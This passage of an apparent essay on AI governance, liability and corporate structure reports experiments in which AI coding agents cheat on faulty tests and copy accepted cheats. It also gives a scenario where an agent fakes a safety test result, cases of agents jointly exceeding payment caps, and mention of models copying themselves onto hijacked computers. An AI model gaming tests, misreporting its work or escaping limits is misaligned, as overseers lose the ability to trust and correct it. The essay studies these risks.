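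Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. Once agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

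Catching a cheat reduced copying by other agents but did not stop it. When Vaid noted in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

Honest agents could help if they spoke up before a cheat was marked as accepted. When a warning in the team's chat named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied a cheat without that label, compared with 82% for a cheat that already had it. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Placement also mattered, as a note in the record itself had almost no effect.

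Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents were silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Several other models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every experiment used programming problems with a single faulty test.

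### How far the resemblance goes

Much of this resembles what happened at NASA. Reviewers approved work because it had passed the usual checks, and colleagues excluded the agents who objected. Warnings worked best before the group had accepted the practice, but Boisjoly's warning about the Challenger launch came after 24 successful shuttle flights.

The causes are partly different, since no customer was pressing these agents and none of them feared for a job. NASA took years to get used to damaged O-rings, whereas an agent could change its behaviour after reading one file. The agents' change was also easy to undo, while NASA's habits survived 17 years and a change of staff. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a second 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes,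 the figures were 39% and 32%.

Agents may also have copied the cheats because the cheats were examples of working code, when every honest attempt failed. That would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. But it can't fully explain the cheating, since the sentence about acceptance raised cheating among agents who had no example to copy.

Prompts therefore matter a lot, and formal roles seem to matter less. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies and found that differences in size, roles and lines of communication had little effect on the gap. Changing the model nearly removed it in two of the three settings. Vaughan drew the opposite lesson from NASA, where new people in much the same system repeated the old mistake. A company that runs AI teams may be able to fix the problem by retraining its models, even though NASA could not fix it by replacing managers, but the news task suggests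 that the company shouldn't count on this. It can at least run the same decision thousands of times and measure how often a warning gets through, which NASA could not do with Challenger.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop a swarm of OpenAI agents that misbehaved outside the laboratory.

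### Staff as a check on their employer

Engineers and clerks can refuse an order, resign, or go to a regulator or the press. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company let the contract lapse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American missile attack, judged it to be a false alarm, and reported it as one.

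*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more generally that as AI systems replace people, organisations need people less and have less reason to respond to what they want. Companies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can withhold their help. Each replacement may make sense on its own, and organisations that hold back lose out to competitors. People could end up with little influence over the institutions that govern their lives, even if no AI system rebels. If they could never recover that influence, the loss would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even with everyone still alive.

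AI has started to replace people, at least in AI development, where Anthropic's models already write much of the company's code. Anthropic expects some institutions to become a mix of people and AI, and others to consist only of AI agents where agents are faster or cheaper.

Human staff are an unreliable check, as the silence at the end of Thiokol's call with NASA before the Challenger launch shows. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, later said he had refused to sign the launch recommendation, and a manager in Utah signed it instead. An AI agent that reports a faulty test 84 times out of 84 might do better than an employee who is afraid to speak up.

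If one copy of an AI model fails to report a danger, other copies of it probably will too. Suppose 50 people know of a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling an outsider. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If 50 copies of the same model all behave alike, the chance is only 2%. Real employees influence one another, so the true difference is smaller. The employer also decides what its agents will refuse to do, and can retrain or replace a model that objects too often. The model has none of the legal protection that whistleblowers have in many countries.

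A company could keep some of the old check by requiring a person's consent for its most dangerous decisions, such as releasing a new model. That person would need to understand the work well enough to object, which gets harder as AI systems do more of it and write the reports the person reads. Lucas, the director of Marshall, was in a similar position on the morning of the Challenger launch. Two of his managers told him that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had agreed to fly, and he saw no reason to ask more.

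## Who answers when machines do much of an organisation's work

Anthropic says it already gives its models a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. Some of that work will go wrong. To decide whether a company lied to a regulator or ignored a danger it knew about, a court normally looks for an employee who knew the truth and acted anyway. There may be no such employee if software made the choice.

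### The skipped test

Suppose a developer's rules require forty safety tests before it releases a model. The company gives the job to a lead AI agent, which divides it among several others. One of them has to test whether the model would help someone make a dangerous virus. The test takes six days of computing, but the release is three days away. The agent copies the result from last year's model and marks the test as complete, and the lead agent reports that the model has passed all forty. The head of safety reads the report, asks two sensible questions, gets confident answers and signs it. She sends a copy to the regulator, and six months later someone uses the model to make such a virus.

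No employee knew that the agent had skipped the test. The head of safety dealt only with the lead agent, which is a realistic arrangement. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a human overseer may communicate only with the lead agent, while that agent and its subagents deal with one another on their own. She could not have checked everything herself. If the agents make 2,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking one day's decisions takes about 67 hours. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that the limit on such arrangements is organisational rather than technical, so better tools will not be enough unless companies also change who is responsible for what.

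AI agents can sometimes exceed an organisation's limits together even when no single agent has broken a rule. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), each agent could approve payments up to a set amount, and the organisation capped the total. The agents together exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, which was possible without any agent exceeding its own limit.

### What a company knows

The size of the problem depends on the legal rule. Under the traditional English rule, only the company's directing mind counts, so even a human employee who skipped the test might not make the company guilty. US federal courts are stricter. Since a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railway, they have treated an ordinary employee's crime as the company's own if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. In 1987 an appeals court in Boston went further and let a jury add together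 what different employees knew, in a case about the Bank of New England's failure to report a customer's large cash withdrawals.

Combining what different employees knew does not help with the skipped test, because no employee knew any part of it. If a junior engineer had skipped the test to meet the deadline and hidden this from the regulator, a US court could have convicted the company of deliberate deception. If an AI agent does the same thing, the company may not be guilty of that offence. A company that preferred not to know would have a reason to give AI agents the work most likely to involve such misconduct.

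Many legal duties, however, don't require actual knowledge. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm regardless of what it knew. In a negligence case, the court asks what a careful company would have done. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have made harm from such behaviour foreseeable, even when nobody could have predicted the particular act. They also argue that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about the company, so if staff use AI agents without approval and someone gets hurt, the directors ought to have known about that use. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for registering AI agents, but this argument does not depend on it.

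The gap therefore mainly affects offences that require knowledge or intent, such as fraud. Even for these, a government can look at whether people knew of the general danger beforehand, rather than whether they knew of each act. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. In the case of the skipped test, a government could ask whether anyone knew that the agents sometimes reported tests they had not run.

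### Are companies and AI systems alike?

If no person knew about the skipped test, perhaps the software did. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) extends his account of companies to AI systems. He defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has a goal for how they should be, and can act on that goal in light of the representation, none of which requires a brain. He also suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics.

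An AI system could then leave a responsibility gap like the one the ferry company left. Its makers, owners and operators might all have been careful, and any faults of theirs might add up to much less than the harm. List compares the designers to parents, who help to shape a child but do not normally answer for what the child does as an adult. He doesn't think that unpredictability alone excuses them. He also doesn't claim that today's systems deserve blame, since a system would first have to be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgement. He proposes that regulators allow an autonomous system in high-stakes work only if it is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. Assets or insurance might have to back that responsibility.

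Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the comparison between companies and AI agents fails because a company consists of people and can act only through them, whereas an AI agent acts by itself once someone has built it. They imagine a racist programmer whose software approves mortgages in a racist pattern. If the programmer has a change of heart, the software carries on as before, but a racist organisation would change if every member did.

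Several familiar arguments about corporate blame depend on a company's human members. Punishing a company gives its shareholders a reason to supervise the managers, but it also hurts cleaners who did nothing wrong. Neither point applies to an AI agent, which has no human members. Bhargava and Velasquez therefore leave open whether AI agents can be responsible, and think that studying companies will not settle the question.

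Bhargava and Velasquez are right that responsible companies do not prove that software can be responsible. But List applies his conditions to AI systems directly, and he agrees that people make up a company whereas they only cause an AI system to exist. A bigger problem for their objection is that companies and AI systems are merging. Suppose a bank's lending decisions are made by mortgage software that discriminates. Even if everyone at the bank had a change of heart, the bank would still discriminate until somebody found the fault. In 2019, Bhargava and Velasquez could write that neither side of the debate disputed that companies need people in order to act. Companies need people less for this as software takes over more of the acting.

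Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that even a robot with every capacity needed for moral agency would not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. If they are right, no improvement in software could make a robot responsible.

### Organisations that are part human and part machine

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the Oxford philosopher David Storrs-Fox considers companies made up of both people and AI agents. We do not think a dog that dirties the carpet is guilty, because dogs cannot understand moral matters. A company can understand them through its people. If AI agents took over many of the jobs at Boeing, the remaining people could still provide this understanding. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is to blame for a particular act only if it could apply its moral understanding to that act. A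 mixed group can do so only if people play an appropriate part in bringing the act about.

The developer seems to fail this condition for the skipped test, because no person had a chance to consider whether to skip it. The head of safety's signature probably does not meet the condition either, since she thought she was approving a model that had passed. The company could still be to blame for decisions that people did make, such as letting agents mark their own tests as complete. Storrs-Fox does not specify which roles people must fill, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

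Storrs-Fox argues that it may not be possible to blame the human staff as a group instead, because they may not be a group agent. The left-handed employees of a university, for example, have no goals and make no decisions as a group, and the few people in a mostly automated company could be in the same position.

Storrs-Fox thinks that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups of people and AI agents, because the group can then be responsible for what they do. But this gives companies a bad incentive, because a company with people in the right places is open to blame and may escape it by removing them. If he is right, the law would have to require companies to have people in those places.

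Others doubt that AI has created a new problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI responsibility gaps reduce either to collective agency or to the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists some of the contributions that AI adds, including standing instructions to the model, the user's request and the actions of other agents. On this view, the law could adapt methods it already uses for companies.

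### Counting the software's acts as the company's

The simplest way to assign responsibility is to treat whatever the software does as something the company did. Courts already do something like this in civil cases. In 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Later that year, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

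The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has argued for extending this approach to a company's state of mind, so that software doing the company's thinking counts as part of the corporate mind. In the case of the skipped test, the agent's records would show that it reported a new result it did not have. If an employee's awareness of this would count against the company, the agent's record would too. Nobody would have to decide whether the agent was conscious or deserved blame. One of List's reviewers similarly argued that employers, who often have to pay for an employee's unreasonable conduct in pursuing the employer's aims, could answer for an AI agent in the same way, even if the agent had no grasp of right and wrong.

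This would remove the advantage of using software to stay ignorant, without creating a new kind of legal person. But a large company's software records far more than anyone could act on. If every record counted as knowledge, a company with a million false alarms would have "known" about any danger that later proved real, and it could protect itself by keeping fewer records. Courts could count only the information that an agent used in the decision at issue, and regulators could require companies to keep the records. List supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would let investigators reconstruct how an AI system reached its decision.

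### Giving AI systems duties and money

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder uses AI agents instead of hiring staff. One agent collects data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes a glowing forecast for investors. Any of them might break the law, and it could be hard to hold the founder liable. Kolt argues that such agents are already subjects of law in practice, because they either obey or break it. Laws in California and New York already refer to AI conduct that would be murder or extortion if a person did it. Kolt therefore favours designing AI systems to comply with the law.

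If that fails, it is unclear how anyone could enforce a duty against software. Bhargava and Velasquez ask whether punishing a self-driving car for killing someone would mean infecting it with a computer virus. In 2017 a European Parliament report suggested exploring a status of "electronic persons" that would make the most sophisticated robots responsible for making good any damage they caused. But a robot can't pay for damage unless it owns something.

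*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes letting AI agents control assets that a court could seize. The court would first have to identify the right agent, which is hard when agents copy themselves, split up a task and disappear once they finish it. Penalising the wrong agent would not deter the one responsible. If Betty commits crimes and her identical twin Anna always gets the blame, Betty has no reason to stop unless she cares about Anna.

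Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp". People would own it and AI agents would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. A managing agent would hold a secret digital key and use it to issue limited permissions. For example, one agent might be allowed to read settings and another to spend up to $100. Banks and customers would check these permissions against a public register. After an accident, investigators could trace the digital signatures back to the A-corp and its owners.

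The A-corp could not escape liability by saying that a rogue subagent had skipped a test, because the law would not recognise any AI agent smaller than the A-corp. Its owners would have limited liability, but courts could set this aside if the owners had given the A-corp too little money. Owners who ordered a wrongful act would be liable for it.

### Would an A-corp be careful?

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to take precautions because AI agents need money and computing power, whatever their goals. If an A-corp injures someone and a court takes its assets, its managing agents have fewer resources to pursue their goals. They therefore have a reason to avoid accidents even if they don't care about the law, and to give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals.

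Some managers will misjudge this, but the second part of the argument is that selection should remove their A-corps. An A-corp that gives its key to a reckless agent will lose its money, either in lawsuits or on that agent's own projects. It then can't buy computing power and shuts down, just as badly run human firms go out of business. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose agents work towards consistent goals and therefore respond sensibly to the threat of liability. Regulators would not need to understand the software or even know how many agents an A-corp contained.

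This is plausible for frequent harms that an A-corp can pay for. But an A-corp is as judgment-proof as any other firm, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than it owns.

When disasters are rare, selection can even favour careless A-corps. Suppose some A-corps do work that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe and bankrupting them. The careful ones spend 2% of their assets a year on precautions that remove the danger, and grow by 5% a year. The careless ones spend nothing on precautions and grow by 7%. After ten years, about 99% of the careless A-corps are still in business, and each is 21% larger than a careful one. Courts could close an A-corp that caused a catastrophe, but only after the harm had occurred.

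Arbel and colleagues mention "catastrophic one-shot harms" as a challenge, but their replies to objections focus on AI systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to turn against people. They argue that courts could confiscate such a system's assets, and that other A-corps that benefit from trade would have a reason to help stop it. The threat of confiscation would not deter a system that expected to win, though the other A-corps might still defeat it.

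Human owners could also abuse the arrangement by putting their most dangerous work into an A-corp with few assets. US parent companies gained similar protection from the *Bestfoods* ruling, and their subsidiaries polluted more afterwards. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and they would increase owners' liability if experience showed it was needed. Waiting for that experience could be disastrous if the harm were the size of a pandemic.

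The argument also assumes that agents must get their computing power through channels the law can control. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 publication by Anthropic on the possibility of AI models copying themselves without access to a data centre. A copy running on hijacked computers would have no bank account that a court could seize.

### Companies with no human owner

An A-corp would always have a human owner, unlike the "algorithmic entities" that the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned about in 2018. These are companies that software controls, with no person behind them. Another law professor, Shawn Bayern, had described how someone might create one. They would set up a limited liability company (LLC), which its members can organise largely as they like, write an agreement binding it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Arbel and colleagues report that LoPucki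 expected such businesses to be useful mostly for crime and wanted to ban algorithms from running them. LoPucki also worried that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least.

Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be human, so a program can't serve on the board. It is easier to put a program in charge of an LLC. Delaware and Wyoming let people form one without disclosing who owns it, and the federal government has exempted US-created companies from reporting their owners. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise "decentralized autonomous organizations", which can govern themselves through a consensus algorithm. Courts are less certain to accept an LLC with no members, since many states dissolve one that has had none for a set period.

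If such a company caused a disaster, there would be no staff whose knowledge a court could examine and no owner to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a large volume of economic activity could have no entity responsible for it, and that this would be especially dangerous when an AI agent becomes important to a fragile network.

Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would reduce this danger, because the law could eventually require every AI agent that deals with the public to act through one. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, as banks check their customers' identities, and could share liability for harm if they didn't. This would make it harder for an unregistered agent to rent computers or open an account. It would be less effective against the criminals LoPucki had in mind. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that money launderers and buyers of illegal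 goods prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. To enforce either a ban or a registration rule, governments would also have to find out who controls each company, which many US states do not ask when someone forms an LLC.

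## Writing the duty into a company's own governance

A Delaware corporation must have human directors, no matter how much of its work software does. Directors are obvious candidates for a safety duty because they can learn more about the company's dangers than most outsiders and can act before an accident. Delaware law already gives them considerable freedom to be careful but does much less to make them use it. A few companies have tried to write stronger safeguards into their charters.

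### What directors may give up for safety

Suppose a board delays a new model for extra testing, which costs the company $5 billion, and a shareholder sues the directors for wasting its money. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. The shareholder would have to overturn that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally from the delay or approved it without looking at the facts. If the shareholder failed, the court would not consider whether the delay was wise, unless it was a decision no rational person could have made. The directors could justify the delay by saying that a disaster would ruin the company's reputation, and they would almost certainly win.

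A board reaches the limit of its discretion when it stops claiming that shareholders will benefit. The directors of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, wanted to protect its community-minded culture, so they adopted a defence against a future takeover by eBay, a minority shareholder. A Delaware court struck the defence down in 2010 because directors of a for-profit company may not openly pursue a purpose other than value for its shareholders. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that, in practice, managers of an ordinary company can get away with sacrificing profit for the public if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. Stopping work on frontier models for a year would be none of these. Shareholders who can't win in court can still vote the directors out.

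The same rule protects reckless boards. If the directors had heard the arguments for more testing but released the model at once, a shareholder who thought this was dangerous would face the same presumption. However, directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, so a legal safety requirement limits them even where danger alone would not.

### The duty to keep watch

Directors must also try to find out what is happening inside their company. In 1996, in a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had faced criminal charges over payments to doctors, a Delaware judge wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system to keep itself informed about legal compliance. Directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to create such a system, or if they create one and deliberately ignore the information it provides. Many charters protect directors from paying damages for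 carelessness, but not for a Caremark breach, which the courts treat as disloyalty to the company.

Shareholders seldom got far with these claims until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria bacteria, which killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that managers had received repeated reports of contamination, while the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell argued that it had dealt with government inspectors, but the court found that this did not show any effort by the board to monitor the risk most critical to its business, and let the suit go ahead.

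Two years later, a lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The court let their main claim proceed.

These cases address failures like the one before the Challenger launch, when a warning did not reach the top decision-makers. A frontier developer whose board never discussed whether its models could help someone make a virus would be in much the same position as Blue Bell. But a board that read a safety report every month and then released a dangerous model anyway would probably have met the duty, because Caremark requires directors to make an honest effort to stay informed but leaves the decision to them.

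It is also unclear how far the duty covers dangerous conduct that is legal. Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations. After Citigroup lost billions on housing-related investments, a Delaware court refused in 2009 to hold its directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk. If a developer's most dangerous decisions are legal, a judge could treat them as business risks too.

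Directors owe all of these duties to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders who bring a Caremark claim sue on the company's behalf, and the company receives any money. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The passengers' families had to bring their own claims. If a catastrophe bankrupted a company, its creditors, including victims with claims against it, might take over the suit. But a settlement of that size would cover only about one part in 42,000 of a $10 trillion harm.

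### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute does not specify how much weight their directors should give to profit, the people affected and the stated public purpose, and Fried and Reiter found no court decision that does. They suggest that a board could give profit a weight of a third, or only a fifth. This discretion removes the limit that the Craigslist directors ran into, so a public benefit corporation can openly give up large profits for safety and keep doing so for years.

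The statute doesn't let the public enforce the purpose. Directors owe no duty to a person just because the company's conduct affects that person, and only shareholders can sue over the balancing. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's share sale therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue over its purpose. When investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, 2% of it was worth $7.6 billion.

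Such a lawsuit would still be very hard to win. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will uphold the way they balance competing interests unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. Even directors who failed that test would usually pay no damages. A shareholder who thought Anthropic spent too much on safety could use the same right to sue.

In 2023 Anthropic described this weakness, writing that its own legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public, while shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. Its remedy was a mission guardian, something OpenAI already had. A mission guardian is a body inside or above a company that can override investors to protect the company's stated purpose.

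### OpenAI's guardians

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit company that the same directors controlled. The company capped investors' profits and advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety and the pace of commercial releases were at least part of the reason. Some directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the dismissal minutes beforehand. When an executive objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

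Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him. On November 22 the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had full legal control of the company, but it could not stop the staff from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because state attorneys general supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. In the restructuring of October 2025, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake in it.

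The attorneys general attached conditions. The Foundation appoints every director of the company. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. On matters of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

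On paper, these are the strongest safety terms at any frontier developer discussed here, and the attorneys general can intervene if the Foundation departs from its mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, the means or the political influence to do so effectively. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supervising themselves. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that Fried expects the current board, which Fried says Altman selected, to do nothing drastic in the near term.

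A private attempt to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit origins failed. Elon Musk, who helped found the nonprofit and left its board in 2018, sued Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, alleging that they had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that suit and filed a similar one two months later. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury ruled against him, Gioino reports. The verdict settled a dispute between founders, one of whom now runs a competitor, and left in place the conditions set by the attorneys general.

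### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board through a special share, Class T. It can't stop a release itself. If the directors wanted to release a model the trustees thought too dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade or replace them.

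As Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's designers also let a supermajority of shareholders, which grows over time, change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this power a kill switch. When they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not published the size of the required majority. The trust's purpose also matches the company's, so trustees must consider profit as well as the public interest. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, must ignore profit on safety matters.

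| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Directors it appoints | All | A majority |
| Can it stop a release itself? | Yes, through its committee | No |
| May directors weigh profit against safety? | No | Yes |
| Who can overrule the guardian? | Attorneys general, if it neglects its mission | A supermajority of shareholders |

The October 2026 filing changed which shareholders hold power. The seven co-founders hold their 50.1% of the votes through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they own. The share also lets them elect every director whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share lapses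 once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

Employees also received a class of shares that can vote only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. If he is right, outside investors can no longer use the kill switch without the founders, and the people best placed to use it are now those whose decisions the trust is supposed to check.

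The founders also have influence on the trust's side of the board. In April 2026 the trust had elected four of the board's seven members, including a co-founder, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario held one of the other three seats. The trust's outside appointees therefore had three votes, one too few to outvote the founders and investors' representatives.

The trustees may not see themselves mainly as judges of AI danger. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher. By October 2026 one seat was empty, and the others belonged to the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust can ask the company for information, but the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers'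 secrets.

### The Ben & Jerry's precedent

Critics usually complain that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees who own shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. They find only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose guardians could override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

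When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors would choose their own successors. These independent directors protected the brand and its social mission, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. The arrangement lasted about two decades without open conflict. According to the directors, it had some effect, since in 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after they objected.

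In July 2021, at the independent directors' insistence and over Unilever's objections, the company announced that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, who also sold ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. The directors wanted to end those sales. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and several lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the manufacturer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

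Fried and Reiter use "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and defeat their own mission. They think OpenAI's first board did both, because it endangered the whole company, Altman stayed, and leading researchers who cared about safety later left to start competing firms. They conclude that guardians work better when investors can remove them, and they expect any future company with guardians to copy Anthropic's kill switch.

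The evidence for harm to investors is mixed. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then. Its chief executive's departure also followed a failed attempt to buy a large healthcare business. Fried has disclosed that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's, treating an unchecked parent company as the threat to the mission.

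It's also hard to know what OpenAI would have been like if the board had done nothing. The researchers who left might have left anyway, and they may have made their new companies safer. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety.

### Should investors be able to remove the guardians?

A guardian matters most when safety is expensive, which is also when investors most want to remove the guardian. In the earlier example, the extra testing cost the firm $4.5 billion more than it saved, so shareholders who cared only about money would vote out trustees who insisted on it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this worry about the provisions that let shareholders amend the trust.

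Fried and Reiter reply that investors probably wouldn't use the switch when humanity was really at risk, because most would not object to the guardians' caution and the rest would fear public criticism or government action. This seems right in an obvious emergency. But the danger may look like a 1% chance of disaster, with experts divided and the best evidence secret. Investors could then sincerely believe that the guardians were being unreasonable, and with billions of dollars at stake, they would have a strong incentive to believe it. Trustees who expected this might never propose the testing, so the switch could weaken them even if nobody used it.

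A high enough threshold for removing guardians would reduce the problem. If removal took 85% of the votes, guardians would need the support of only a little over 15% to stay. They would also have a reason to explain themselves to shareholders in advance, as OpenAI's board failed to do. Anthropic's founders could protect the trust from impatient investors if they agreed with the trust. But they also have a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, which made each founder's roughly 240 million shares worth about $20 billion, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

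The two failures don't clearly support the kill switch either, because both sets of guardians lost their seats without one. OpenAI's directors left within days under pressure from staff and investors. Unilever separated its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, into a new company in 2025. That company then imposed term limits that removed the Ben & Jerry's chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. A formal right of removal might have made both boards more cautious, but their lack of real power seems to have hurt them at least as much as their freedom from investors.

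This evidence comes from only three companies. Even if only half of fully protected guardians failed, the first two would both fail with a probability of one in four. The only company with a kill switch has avoided an open conflict since 2023, but Ben & Jerry's also avoided one for about twenty years. Fried and Reiter considered foundations that control larger businesses, such as those behind Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, but set them aside because the foundations depend on the companies' profits to fund their work. None of the three cases shows guardians holding back a profitable product because it might kill people, so we can't infer from them whether removable guardians would do so.

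The power to remove guardians could go to a court or an attorney general instead of investors. Either could remove guardians for acting in bad faith or ignoring their mission, but not merely for costing shareholders money. OpenAI's conditions partly do this, although they depend on officials who may be too busy to act. Guardians at one or two companies would still do little about competitors, which, as Fried and Reiter point out, would rush to take over any profitable work the guarded companies gave up.

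## Making firms pay through liability and insurance

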